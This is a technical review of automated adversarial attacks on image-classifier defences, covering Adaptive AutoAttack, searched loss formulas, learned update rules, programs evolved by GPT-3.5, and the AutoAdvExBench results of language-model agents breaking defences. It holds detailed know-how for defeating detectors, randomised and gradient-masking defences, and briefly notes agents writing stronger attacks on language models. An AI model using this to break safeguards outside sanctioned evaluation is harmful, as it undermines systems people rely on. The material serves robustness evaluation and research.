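AutoAE and the ensembles in *Adversarial Frontiers* consist of attacks that work well on familiar models. A defence that compresses each image, adds randomness or rejects suspicious inputs may need a different attack. Specialists therefore write adaptive attacks, which target the weak points of one defence. *Claudini* (2026) describes this as the field's settled principle, but the work is slow and easy to get wrong. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, say that careless evaluations have often held back progress even in research on small changes to images.

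Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, point to 13 defences that specialists broke by hand in 2020. Each had come with an adaptive attack of its own, and each of those attacks had been too weak. Their tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, automates part of the work. It searches for a combination of loss, attack settings and changes to the network that breaks the defence at hand. (Liu and colleagues' 2022 method has almost the same name but is unrelated.)

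The tool did no better than AutoAttack on leading adversarially trained models. On nine defences that use a detector, randomness or gradient masking, it lowered robust accuracy by 3 to 38 points more than AutoAttack did, though only part of that difference came from the loss function.

### What the search can change

The tool builds each loss from one of five formulas. Here $Z$ stands for the model's scores and $y$ for the true class, and an untargeted attack maximises the expression on the right:

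| Formula | Untargeted version |
| --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | $-\log p_y$ |
| Margin (Yao and colleagues call it hinge) | $\max_{i \ne y} Z_i - Z_y$ |
| True-class score | $-Z_y$ |
| DLR | the margin divided by $Z_{\pi_1} - Z_{\pi_3}$ |
| Logit matching | $\lVert Z(x') - Z(x) \rVert_2^2$ |

The scores can be logits or softmax probabilities, except that cross-entropy always uses probabilities. The attack can be untargeted, can target each of the $n$ most likely classes in turn, or can move towards a target $t$ and away from $y$ at once. This gives $(4 \times 2 + 1) \times 3 = 27$ variants, not counting the choice of $n$.

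Some of the variants coincide. Combining both aims with cross-entropy gives

$$\log p_t - \log p_y = z_t - z_y,$$

which is the loss in Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack, and the true-class score on logits leads to the same expression. The untargeted margin on probabilities is the probability margin loss that Xie and colleagues studied in 2024.

The search also chooses among eight attack algorithms, including PGD, APGD, FAB and Square. Some of the others are old and weak, which can be an advantage against a detector. Each algorithm has its own settings. For example, APGD can run for 20 to 500 iterations, and the share of steps that must raise the loss to count as progress can range from 50% to 90%. AutoAttack fixes this share at 75%. Other settings control random starts, restarts and, for randomised defences, how many gradients to average at each step.

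Finally, the tool can alter a copy of the network to make it easier to attack. It can delete any layer whose input and output have the same size. It can also keep a layer but replace its gradient with that of a simpler function, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The simpler function is either the identity function or a small network trained to imitate the layer. BPDA helps with steps like image compression, which have no useful gradient.

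The attack uses the altered copy only to produce candidate images. An image counts as broken only if it fools the original model, so the result is still an upper bound on robust accuracy.

### How the search works

Trying every combination on 10,000 images would take far too long, so the tool starts with small samples and gradually discards weak candidates:

1. Attack altered copies of the network with APGD on cross-entropy. Try every gradient replacement, then every layer removal, and keep the version that works best.
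2. Set aside the images that earlier attacks in the sequence have already broken, and draw 100 of the rest.
3. Try 64 attacks on the sample. After each trial, a statistical model called a tree of Parzen estimators compares the settings of the better and worse attacks so far, then proposes settings that are common among the better ones and rare among the worse.
4. Keep the best 16 attacks and test them on 200 images. Keep the best four and test them on 400.
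5. Add the winner to the sequence, and return to step 2 until the sequence has three attacks.

Step 4 is a form of successive halving that keeps a quarter of the candidates each round instead of half. The score is the share of images broken, with a small cross-entropy term to separate attacks that break equally many. An attack fails if it exceeds its time limit, which is usually between half a second and three seconds per image.

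Choosing one attack takes $64 \times 100 + 16 \times 200 + 4 \times 400 = 11{,}200$ attacks on single images, and choosing three takes 33,600, slightly more than running three attacks on the whole test set.

The tool selects attacks using some of the same images on which it then reports robust accuracy. This overlap does no harm when the attacked model has no randomness, because an altered image that fools the model counts as a success however the evaluator found it. The same overlap would be a serious mistake when training a classifier, which could score well by memorising the test set.

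Step 1 always uses cross-entropy, so it can miss a change to the network that would help only attacks that use a different loss.

### Results on 24 defences

Yao and colleagues tested the tool on 24 CIFAR-10 defences. They gave AutoAttack the gradient replacements too, since its gradient attacks would otherwise have failed on every defence with a non-differentiable layer. Half of the results show the pattern:

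| Robust accuracy (%) by defence | Type | ε | AutoAttack | Searched attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gowal and colleagues (2021) | Adversarial training | 8/255 | 62.80 | 62.79 |
| Carmon and colleagues (2019) | Adversarial training | 8/255 | 59.53 | 59.51 |
| Sehwag and colleagues (2020) | Adversarial training | 8/255 | 57.14 | 57.16 |
| Stutz and colleagues (2020) | Detector | 0.03 | 77.64 | 39.54 |
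| Metzen and colleagues (2017) | Detector | 4/255 | 6.17 | 3.04 |
| Hu and colleagues (2019) | Detector | 8/255 | 6.25 | 3.07 |
| Guo and colleagues (2018) | Randomised | 4/255 | 22.30 | 12.14 |
| Wu and colleagues (2020), random rotation added | Randomised | 8/255 | 49.53 | 41.99 |
| Grathwohl and colleagues (2020), random rotation added | Randomised | 8/255 | 22.29 | 13.45 |
| Xiao and colleagues (2020) | Masking | 4/255 | 19.82 | 11.11 |
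| Xiao and colleagues (2020), adversarially trained | Masking | 4/255 | 64.91 | 63.56 |
| Grathwohl and colleagues (2020), masking layers added | Masking | 8/255 | 15.27 | 5.24 |

On the five models from the top of RobustBench, the tool's results ranged from 0.08 points better than AutoAttack's to 0.02 points worse. These differences are smaller than the variation between searches. Three searches on the Wu model without rotation gave 60.43%, 60.04% and 60.01%, compared with 60.04% for AutoAttack. The attacks that the tool found for these models were mostly versions of APGD, so they offered little improvement over AutoAttack.

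**Detectors.** A detector refuses to classify images that it finds suspicious, so an altered image that fools the classifier is a failure for the attacker if the detector rejects it. Yao and colleagues therefore use a different definition of robust accuracy for these defences:

$$1 - \frac{\text{images with an accepted version that the model gets wrong}}{\text{images with an accepted version}},$$

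where an image's two versions are the original and the altered one. If the detector accepts at least one version of 80 images, and the model misclassifies an accepted version of 20 of them, robust accuracy is 75%.

None of the attacks in the search takes the detector into account when altering an image. The tool adapts by scoring attacks with the detector switched on, which favours attacks that happen to get past it. Against Stutz and colleagues' defence, it chose two runs of Square with the DLR loss and one run of APGD with the margin between probabilities as its loss. AutoAttack also includes both algorithms, but with other losses and settings, and it left robust accuracy 38 points higher.

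The attack that Stutz and colleagues designed for this defence left 36.9%, or 31.6% with gradient-free attacks added. The tool did worse with three attacks, leaving 39.54%. With eight, it left 26.87% and beat both of those results, even though its search space lacked one of the main components of their attack.

The tool didn't always match handmade attacks. It left the Hu detector with 3.07% robust accuracy, while an earlier handmade attack had left 0%. The attack it found was PGD with a loss based only on one class's probability. Yao and colleagues think this worked because a weak attack doesn't cause the overconfidence that the detector would flag.

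Against randomised defences, the searched attacks lowered robust accuracy by 7.5 to 10.2 points more than AutoAttack's version for randomised models did. Yao and colleagues attribute the gain to settings that use more computation, as well as to different algorithms and losses. On the two models with random rotation, the searched attacks took 1.8 and 3.3 times as long as AutoAttack, so part of the gain there comes from extra computation.

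Xiao and colleagues' masking defence relies on a discontinuous function. The standard search lowered the robust accuracy of its adversarially trained version by only 1.35 points, to 63.56%. When Yao and colleagues raised the time limit from one second per image to 30, robust accuracy fell to 17.70%.

That 47-point drop is the second largest in the study, but it has little to do with the loss function. The longer time limit let the tool use NES (natural evolution strategies), which estimates each gradient from hundreds or thousands of forward passes and couldn't finish in a second. The final attack took 38 hours, while AutoAttack took less than three.

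### How much comes from the loss?

Yao and colleagues tested the loss and the attack settings separately on the nine models with a budget of 4/255. Limiting the search to untargeted cross-entropy and the untargeted true-class score lowered its average score by 3 points. Keeping each attack's usual loss and tuning only its settings lowered robust accuracy by an average of 5.5 points compared with the best of four standard attacks at their default settings. The two tests have different baselines, so the figures don't prove that settings matter more than the loss. But poor settings can be as misleading as a poor loss. On one model, robust accuracy under PGD was 35.0% with the default settings and 17.3% after tuning, mainly because the tuned attack took more and larger steps.

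Masking layers are harder to separate from the loss. Yao and colleagues added the same two layers to two existing models. One layer compresses the image as a JPEG file, and the other, called a reverse sigmoid, distorts the model's output to make its gradients misleading. Since neither layer should make a model truly robust, a good attack ought to get back to about the figure for the model without them:

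| Robust accuracy (%) | Wu model | Grathwohl model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the added layers, searched attack | 60.01 | 5.16 |
| With them, APGD on cross-entropy, JPEG gradient replaced | 70.5 | 84.0 |
| With them, AutoAttack | 60.72 | 15.27 |
| With them, searched attack | 60.04 | 5.24 |

The second row shows how badly cross-entropy can fail on the Grathwohl model. With the reverse sigmoid apparently still in place, measured robustness was 79 points too high. AutoAttack also left that layer in place but used other losses and a gradient-free attack, and it removed most of the error. The tool deleted both layers and removed the last ten points. Deleting them probably accounts for nearly all of that drop, because AutoAttack reached practically the same figure as the tool on the model without the layers.

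On the Wu model, Yao and colleagues also credit the removal of the layers, but their list of the tool's changes shows that it removed neither layer. It replaced the gradient of the JPEG step and ran APGD with the margin loss and targeted DLR. This came within 0.03 points of the original model, so a better loss can sometimes be as effective as removing a layer.

Yao and colleagues say that more suitable losses also strengthened the attacks on two of the Xiao models, but this is less convincing. On the first model, robust accuracy fell from 19.82% to 11.11%, and the leading attack was APGD with $-p_y$. Apart from rounding, this is the same as APGD on cross-entropy, which AutoAttack already contains. On the second, robust accuracy fell from 5.40% to 2.31%, and the leading attack was Square with the margin loss, which AutoAttack also contains. Longer runs and more restarts probably explain much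 of both gains. Croce and Hein had already found that extra queries and restarts made Square much stronger against this defence.

The tool's choices give some indication of which losses are useful. Yao and colleagues observe that it selected cross-entropy less often than the margin loss or DLR, which they see as a reason not to use cross-entropy by default. Counting the losses in their list of attacks gives:

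| Loss | All three attacks | First attack only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DLR | 19 | 5 |
| Margin | 17 | 9 |
| True-class score | 16 | 6 |
| Cross-entropy | 15 | 2 |
| Logit matching | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed by the algorithm | 4 | 2 |

Over all 72 attacks, cross-entropy is only slightly behind. The first attack in each sequence is better evidence, because once it has broken nearly every image that can be broken, the choice of the next two is almost arbitrary. Cross-entropy was used first on only two defences. On one it was in its targeted form, and on the other it was combined with a target, which makes it equal to $z_t - z_y$. Plain untargeted cross-entropy was never used first, although its equivalent $-p_y$ was once.

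One reason may be adversarial training. Yao and colleagues suggest that training a model on attacks that maximise cross-entropy can make it resistant to those attacks without making it equally resistant to attacks that use other losses.

### What the search costs

Once the tool has found an attack, running it takes less time than AutoAttack on 18 of the 24 defences, and it is 3.6 times faster on the largest model. With the search included, the tool took 1.2 to 22 times as long as AutoAttack on all 24 defences. For an ordinary adversarially trained model, the extra time brings almost no benefit.

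The search still works well in a larger search space. Yao and colleagues quadrupled the space by adding useless attacks and losses, and average robust accuracy over eight models rose only from 9.96% to 10.30%. With 96 trials per attack instead of 64, it fell back to 9.97%. Halving the initial sample to 50 images gave 10.12%, still below AutoAttack's average of 12.87%. The Parzen estimator beat random search by only 1.3 points on average, so most of the tool's strength must come from the attacks and losses it can choose from.

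The tool's main limit is that it can only combine known techniques, and Yao and colleagues expected people to go on designing new kinds of attack. It also doesn't use results from earlier models when it searches for an attack on a new one. Because the search doesn't balance running time against strength, it may select a slow attack where a fast one would be enough.

### Tuning a single attack

A smaller search may be enough when the model has no unusual components. In 2023, Floris, Mura and colleagues tuned one attack for each model instead of choosing among many (*Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization*). They started from Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN), which, like other minimum-norm attacks, gives the whole robustness curve in one run. At each iteration, FMN moves the image along the gradient of the loss and then adjusts the perturbation budget.

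The HO-FMN method leaves the budget adjustment unchanged and searches over the rest of the attack. It chooses between cross-entropy and the margin loss, between two optimisers (SGD, which takes plain gradient steps with optional momentum, and Adam, which scales the step for each pixel), and among four schedules for the step size. For each combination, it also tunes numerical settings such as the initial step. The best configuration has the smallest median change to the image.

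Floris and colleagues tested the combinations on nine robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. These are some of the average robust accuracies at 8/255, where AutoAttack's average was 64%:

| Optimiser and step schedule | Margin loss | Cross-entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adam, smaller steps when progress stalls | 64 | 96 |
| Adam, smaller steps at preset points | 67 | 83 |
| SGD, smaller steps at preset points | 68 | 86 |
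| SGD, steps shrinking along a cosine curve | 67 | 90 |

The loss mattered far more than the other choices. With the margin loss, all the combinations were within four points of each other, and the worst beat the best cross-entropy combination by 15 points. The choices also depended on each other. The best optimiser and schedule for the margin loss were among the worst for cross-entropy, so tuning each choice separately could easily have led to a poor attack.

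Cross-entropy is usually only a few points behind with PGD or APGD on similar models, so most of the gap in the table must come from how it interacts with FMN.

The best combination matched AutoAttack less closely on individual models than on average, ranging from seven points below it to five above. Floris and colleagues used 100 images for tuning, but every accuracy in the comparison is a multiple of 2%, as it would be with 50. Chance alone could produce differences of this size on such a small sample. They then ran two tuned versions on 1,000 other images and got results comparable to AutoAttack's.

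HO-FMN produces a good robustness curve from one attack. It can't delete a layer or average over randomness, and all nine models it was tested on were conventional robust networks, so it wouldn't replace Yao and colleagues' tool on an unusual defence.

### Agents that write their own attacks

A language-model agent can read a defence's code, write an attack, run it and revise it, without needing a preset list of options. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents do this on 75 defences. Of these, 51 are implementations from research projects, and 24 are published defences rewritten for a self-study course to be easy to analyse.

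Carlini and colleagues narrowed more than 600,000 papers down to 211 that proposed suitably varied defences and had public code. They could get the code to run for only 46. The agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images within the perturbation budget. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

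Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) give higher scores in the conference version, published that July:

| Agent | Course defences broken (%) | Research defences broken (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (March version) | 54 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79 | 30 |
| Best set of agents together | 87 | 37 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 broke almost the same number of course defences, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many research defences. The two groups of defences differ mostly in their code, since the course defences are also real methods from the literature.

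In the March version, Carlini and colleagues divided the task into four stages, which helped the agents a great deal and showed where they failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in the required form, obtained usable gradients for 22, carried out a successful one-step attack on 13 and broke 11 with a full attack. Half of its 40 failures therefore came before it had computed any gradients. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that the version didn't have.

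Some of the later failures were closer to the problems that Yao and colleagues' tool addresses. In one case, the agent replaced the gradient of a non-differentiable step with the sum of the input pixels, which isn't zero but is useless for finding adversarial examples. Giving the agents a published paper that explained how to break the defence hardly helped.

A score of 100% is probably out of reach, because the collection includes adversarially trained models. One of them, TRADES, classifies 85.4% of the benchmark's original images correctly. An agent would have to push its accuracy below half of that, or 42.7%, but the strongest known attacks leave it at about 53%. The best agent left it at 57.2%, four points higher than AutoAttack did, so an evaluator would have done better to run that standard tool on a model like this.

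Agents did better on Xiao and colleagues' defence, which has misleading gradients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced its robust accuracy to 2.0% at a perturbation budget of 8/255. On Hu and colleagues' detector, the best agent reduced robust accuracy to 36.4%, compared with 3.07% for Yao and colleagues' tool, though the two tests may count rejected images differently.

The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in the March version. There seem to be no published scores for models released since July 2025. Newer agents would probably break more of the research defences, because many of the early failures were ordinary programming problems.

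## Can a program write a better loss than people have?

Yao and colleagues' tool chooses among five loss formulas that people wrote. AutoLoss-AR, which Xia and colleagues introduced in 2021, builds the formula itself from basic operations such as addition, exponentials and softmax. On seven adversarially trained models not used in the search, its formulas left robust accuracy 0.8 to 2.4 points lower than the best handmade loss, with the same number of attack steps. The formulas look odd, and three of them never use the true label. But until an input is misclassified, at least two of the formulas behave much like a familiar combination of cross-entropy far from the decision boundary and margin loss close to it.

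### How the search works

AutoLoss-AR treats a loss as an expression tree. The leaves of the tree are inputs, each branching point applies an operation to what lies below it, and the top of the tree gives the loss. There are four possible inputs: the logits $z$, the numbers 0 and 1, and the true label as a list $q$, which has a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class. The twelve operations are:

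- addition and multiplication, which combine two branches
- negation, absolute value, inverse, square root, square, exponential and logarithm, which change each number separately
- maximum, sum and softmax, which work across the classes

Cross-entropy is a small tree in this system that applies softmax to $z$, takes the logarithm, multiplies by $q$ and negates the result. Multiplying by $q$ leaves only the true class's term, so summing over the classes gives $-\log p_y$.

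The search uses genetic programming, a genetic algorithm whose candidates are programs or formulas:

1. Generate 100 random trees, none more than 25 levels deep.
2. Attack 1,000 images with 10 steps of PGD on each loss. The loss's fitness is the model's error rate on the altered images, or zero if the formula produces an invalid number.
3. Choose parents by tournament, with three random trees in each.
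4. Exchange branches between parents with probability 0.5, and change parts of a tree with probability 0.3.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 50 generations.

One search tests about 5,000 losses and takes about 50 million gradient steps. AutoAttack needs at most 19 million to evaluate 10,000 test images, so a search makes sense mainly if the evaluator can reuse the result.

The fitness is the error rate under a real attack, $R''$ from the first section. A loss can therefore score well because its maximum is in the right place or because PGD can climb it easily.

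### Searching on ten models

Xia and colleagues ran the search on ten adversarially trained models, eight for CIFAR-10 and two for CIFAR-100. They compared the best loss it found with five handmade attacks: PGD on cross-entropy and the margin loss, and APGD on those two losses and on DLR. Every attack had 100 steps.

On all ten models, the searched loss reduced robust accuracy further than the best of the five handmade attacks did. The difference ranged from 0.22 to 1.61 percentage points and averaged 0.73. It was largest on a CIFAR-10 model from Sehwag and colleagues, where robust accuracy fell from 56.37% to 54.76%.

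A single search doesn't always find a loss that beats the best handmade one. For six of the models, Xia and colleagues ran the search 15 times each, and 8 to 12 runs per model succeeded, for a total of 65 out of 90. At these rates, three searches would all fail about 3% of the time, so an evaluator could reliably get an improvement by running a few and keeping the best loss.

### Five formulas on unseen models

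Xia and colleagues then simplified the best trees into five formulas, which they call BS1 to BS5 (for "best searched"). In the table, $\sigma$ stands for softmax and $p = \sigma(z)$ for the model's probabilities. Where an expression gives one number per class, the loss is the sum of those numbers.

| Loss | Formula | Uses the true label? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BS1 | $\exp(10\,p / \max p)$ | No |
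| BS2 | $\exp(-\max \sigma(z + 2\sigma(5z)))$ | No |
| BS3 | $\sigma(-\sigma(2z e^{z})) \times (\sigma(2z) + 2q)$ | Yes |
| BS4 | $(\sigma(\sigma(2z) + z - q) - q)^2$ | Yes |
| BS5 | $\exp(-\max(\sigma(z + e^{\sigma(z + e^{z}) + 1}) + 1))$ | No |

They tested the formulas on seven other CIFAR-10 models at three perturbation budgets, using both PGD and APGD. Of the 210 resulting accuracies, 207 were lower than the best handmade result for the same model and budget. The best searched result was 0.78 to 2.30 points lower at 8/255, 1.28 to 2.08 points lower at 10/255 and 0.87 to 2.37 points lower at 12/255. (These differences are calculated from the accuracies, because one printed difference of 5.08 points should be 2.08.)

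Picking the best of ten searched results for each model flatters the formulas a little. Averaging each loss over the seven models, always with APGD, avoids this:

| Loss | Robust accuracy at 8/255 (%) | Robust accuracy at 10/255 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 56.02 | 45.76 |
| DLR | 55.44 | 45.95 |
| Margin | 54.75 | 44.92 |
| BS1 | 53.60 | 43.36 |
| BS4 | 53.48 | 43.12 |
| BS2 | 53.41 | 43.04 |
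| BS3 | 53.40 | 43.16 |
| BS5 | 53.37 | 43.02 |

All five formulas beat the margin loss by more than a point, and the best and worst differ by only 0.23 points at 8/255, so an evaluator could pick any of them and get most of the benefit. At that budget, switching between PGD and APGD changed robust accuracy by at most 0.17 points for any formula and model. The formulas also remained effective at larger budgets and with ten times as many steps as the search used.

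The best independent support comes from Guo and colleagues' tests of MOS-Attack. On all 17 models, including five for ImageNet, the strongest of the eight single losses was one of BS1 to BS4. An ensemble is still needed, because the lowest robust accuracy these formulas reach on the Carmon model, 59.80%, is slightly above AutoAttack's.

### How a loss can work without the label

BS1 compares every class's probability with the highest one. Here are its values for two sets of probabilities:

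| Probabilities | Leader's term | Runner-up's term | Third term | BS1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | $e^{10}$ = 22,026 | $e^{5}$ = 148 | $e^{1.67}$ = 5 | about 22,200 |
| (0.5, 0.45, 0.05) | $e^{10}$ = 22,026 | $e^{9}$ = 8,103 | $e^{1}$ = 3 | about 30,100 |

The leader's term never changes, so the loss can rise only if other classes catch up with the leader. While the model is still correct, the leader is the true class, and the attacker wants another class to catch up with it. The attack doesn't need the label because the model's prediction already gives the true class.

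The gradient shows which rivals matter most. As long as the true class leads, the gradients of both cross-entropy and BS1 have the form

$$\sum_{i \ne y} w_i \, (\nabla z_i - \nabla z_y),$$

with different weights:

$$w_i^{\mathrm{CE}} = p_i, \qquad w_i^{\mathrm{BS1}} = 10\, r_i\, e^{10 r_i}, \qquad r_i = \frac{p_i}{p_y}.$$

When the model is confident, every $r_i$ is small and the exponential is close to 1. The BS1 weights are then nearly proportional to $p_i$, so the attack moves in the same direction as with cross-entropy. When a rival class comes close to the true class, the exponential makes the rival's weight very large, and BS1 becomes almost a pure margin loss.

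BS2 has a similar effect through a different mechanism. The outer exponential doesn't affect the signs of the gradient, so under the $\ell_\infty$ update BS2 amounts to lowering the highest probability in $\sigma(z + 2\sigma(5z))$. Without the added term $2\sigma(5z)$, this would be the model's ordinary confidence in the true class, and lowering that confidence moves the image in the same direction as cross-entropy does. All of BS2's advantage over cross-entropy before the first mistake must come from the added term. This term raises the leading logit by almost 2 when the lead is clear, and by less when another logit is close. Closing the gap reduces this increase, so the attack concentrates more on the runner-up.

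The next table shows how much weight each loss gives the runner-up compared with the third class. Each set of probabilities lists the true class first.

| Probabilities | Cross-entropy | BS1 | BS2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) | 2 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 3 | 84 | 5.3 |
| (0.5, 0.45, 0.05) | 9 | 26,800 | 109 |

Yu and Xu's MIFPE and Xie and colleagues' probability margin loss follow the same pattern. Antoniou and colleagues' switch from cross-entropy to the margin loss has a similar effect and lowered robust accuracy by about as much as the searched formulas do. The search found this pattern without being directed to it, which makes it more likely that the pattern itself helps.

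BS5 has the same structure as BS2, with a different bonus for the leading class. BS4 is the squared error between the label and modified probabilities.

### Why do the formulas beat handmade losses?

Xia and colleagues suggest two reasons. The formulas may match the 0-1 loss better, so that a high value more often means a misclassified image, and they may be easier for PGD to maximise.

BS3 fits the first explanation well. For positive logits of ordinary size, $2ze^z$ grows so steeply that the inner softmax puts nearly all its weight on the leading class. With ten classes, the outer softmax then gives the leading class a weight of about 0.04 and every other class about 0.11. Because the factor $2q$ makes the true class's weight count most, the loss depends mainly on whether that class leads. In this limit, the loss stays below 0.18 for every correctly classified image and above 0.25 for every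 misclassified one, so it is close to the 0-1 loss. Unlike the 0-1 loss, it also has a useful slope before the jump, because the term $\sigma(2z)$ makes it rise as the model loses confidence in the true class.

The match is much looser for the three formulas that don't use a label. BS1 does correct cross-entropy's mistake in the first section's example, where image A is correctly classified with probabilities (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) and image B is misclassified with (0.45, 0.50, 0.05). BS1 is about 25,600 at A and 30,100 at B, so it correctly ranks B higher. But it would give B the same value if the leading class were the true one.

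BS1 can also favour a correctly classified image over a misclassified one. Suppose the model gives one image probabilities of (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and another (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), with the true class first. Only the second image is misclassified, but BS1 is about 40,100 for the first and 22,000 for the second. Once an image is misclassified, the true class may be the runner-up, so the attack starts pushing the image back towards it. An evaluator using BS1, BS2 or BS5 should therefore check the prediction after every step. Xia and colleagues probably did so, since the formulas performed well and an attack that kept only the last image would often have lost misclassified images it had already found.

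The second explanation must account for most of the improvement, because no formula can have a better maximum than the margin loss. When a searched formula beats the margin loss, it must be because PGD gets closer to a misclassified image in the steps available.

Xia and colleagues' own evidence is only the few plots mentioned in the first section. Each plot shows the losses on a flat slice through the space of images, defined by

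$$x + \alpha\,(x'_{\mathrm{HC}} - x) + \beta\,(x'_{\mathrm{BS}} - x), \qquad 0 \le \alpha, \beta \le 1,$$

where $x'_{\mathrm{HC}}$ is the result of an attack with a handmade loss and $x'_{\mathrm{BS}}$ the result with a searched one. They chose images on which the handmade loss had failed and the searched loss had succeeded. Such a slice always contains a place where the searched loss did well, so it can illustrate the explanations but can't show how often either applies. Images on which the handmade loss did better would have made a useful comparison.

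### Where the formulas could fail

Every model in these tests was adversarially trained, and such models usually have small gaps between their logits. Unlike DLR, all five formulas depend on the scale of the logits. With the logits (300, 50, 0) from the first section, BS1, BS2 and BS4 have a gradient of exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic, as cross-entropy does. BS3 and BS5 contain $e^z$, which overflows in 32-bit arithmetic once a logit passes about 88.

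BS3 and BS5 have another weakness. Adding the same number to all of a model's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged, but it changes $e^z$ and so changes these two losses. Two models that behave identically could therefore get different robustness estimates.

These problems follow from how the search measured fitness. It rewarded losses that worked on the model at hand, and handling extreme logits safely doesn't improve a loss on ordinary robust models. Including a few models with masked gradients in the search might produce safer formulas. Until someone tests that, the five formulas are better suited to strengthening attacks on conventional models than to checking an unfamiliar defence.

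### Learning the update rule instead

Another way to automate an attack is to keep the loss and learn how to climb it. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (MAMA), replace the sign operation in PGD with a small recurrent neural network. The network receives the gradient at each step, remembers something about earlier gradients and returns the next direction:

$$x_{t+1} = P(x_t + \alpha\, g_t), \qquad [g_t, h_{t+1}] = m_\phi(\nabla_t, h_t).$$

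Here $\nabla_t$ is the gradient of the chosen loss, $h_t$ the network's memory, $g_t$ the direction and $\phi$ the network's learned parameters. The same network handles every pixel separately, which keeps it small. Training adjusts $\phi$ to maximise

$$\sum_t \Big( \ell(f(x_t), y) - \lambda \lVert g_t - \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_t) \rVert_2^2 \Big), \qquad \lambda = 0.1,$$

so the network learns to raise the loss over the whole run without straying too far from PGD. The penalty makes training faster and more stable. Training also has to pass through the projection $P$, whose gradient is zero for any pixel that it clips. Yang and colleagues treat the projection as the identity function when they compute gradients, because otherwise the learning signal would fade over a long run.

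The learned rule helps consistently, but only slightly. On the 2019 model of Hendrycks and colleagues, 20 steps of PGD with cross-entropy left 57.89% robust accuracy. Switching to the margin loss lowered it by 1.12 points to 56.77%, and then switching to a learned rule as well lowered it by another 0.14 points to 56.63%. Xia and colleagues tested the same model with 100 steps, and their formulas lowered its robust accuracy by up to 1.26 points compared with the best handmade loss. Xu and colleagues' learned attacker also gained much less from learned operations and step sizes than from a better loss.

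A rule trained on one defence might not work on another, so Yang and colleagues also trained a shared version on four defences. Each training round uses three of them to make a trial update to the rule, then tests the updated rule on the fourth. The training rewards success on both the first three and the fourth. In a single 20-step run on the Hendrycks model, which was not among the four, the shared rule left accuracy at about 56.75%, practically the same as plain PGD.

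The shared rule did better in a larger test with 20 restarts of 100 steps. This test chose starting points using random class weights, the idea that Liu and colleagues later built on. Across 12 defences, the rule lowered robust accuracy by 0.05 to 0.18 points compared with the same attack without it. The gains were about as large on the eight unseen defences as on the four used in training. The full attack left robust accuracy 0.03 to 0.40 points lower than AutoAttack did, but most of that advantage came from the restarts and starting points.

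One clear advantage of MAMA over a searched formula is that it works with any differentiable loss. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it improved attacks based on cross-entropy, DLR and MultiTargeted. Nobody seems to have combined a learned rule with one of Xia and colleagues' formulas.

### Programs written by language models

Genetic programming changes formulas at random and keeps the good ones by selection, whereas a language model can suggest changes that are more likely to make sense. *L-AutoDA* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to decision-based attacks, in which the attacker sees only the predicted label. Such an attack has no gradient and no surrogate loss. It starts from an image that the target model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original, keeping each move that brings it closer without restoring the correct label.

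The language model, GPT-3.5, wrote only the function that proposes the next move. The function takes the original image $x_0$, the best altered image so far $x_1$, random noise $n$ and a step size $s$. A fixed rule outside the function adjusts $s$ so that about a quarter of the proposals succeed.

The search kept ten programs in each of 20 generations. For crossover, it gave GPT-3.5 two programs and asked for a better one, and for mutation it asked for a small change to one program. Fitness was the average $\ell_2$ distance from the original after 8,000 queries, measured on just eight CIFAR-10 images.

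The language model reduces the number of programs the search has to try. AutoDA, an earlier system described in *Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks* (2021), generated about 125 billion random programs of up to 20 operations in a specially designed language. The later search needed roughly 200 candidates, written in ordinary Python, although its comparison didn't include AutoDA's attacks.

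The final program proposes

$$x = x_1 + s\Big(d + \frac{d}{m}\Big) + s\Big(n + \frac{s\,n}{m}\Big), \qquad d = x_0 - x_1, \quad m = \max(\lVert d \rVert_2, \lVert n \rVert_2).$$

The program simplifies to very nearly $x_1 + s(d + n)$, a small step towards the original, plus noise. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so standard random noise has a length of about 55, and dividing by $m$ makes the extra terms less than 2% of the main ones.

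On 1,000 images, where success meant a distance below 0.5, the results depended heavily on the number of queries:

| Success rate (%) | 2,500 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary Attack | 14.7 | 26.2 | 65.5 |
| HopSkipJump | 9.2 | 16.1 | 24.6 |
| Program written by GPT-3.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 80.3 |

The evolved program was best at 10,000 queries but almost useless at 5,000, even though its average distance was the lowest at every stage. Its distances vary little between images, so nearly all the images cross the threshold at about the same time, late in the run. The fitness measured only the average distance after 8,000 queries, so nothing favoured early successes. An evaluator who wants a quick attack would have to include speed in the fitness.

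Agents that write a whole attack, as in AutoAdvExBench, face problems that a better loss formula would rarely solve. Where an agent's one-step attack worked but its full attack failed, Carlini and colleagues blame misleading gradients that the agent never fixed. General-purpose coding agents working without the benchmark's stages broke none of the defences. *Claudini* reports more success against language models, where agents wrote stronger attack algorithms than existing ones, mostly by recombining parts of earlier methods.

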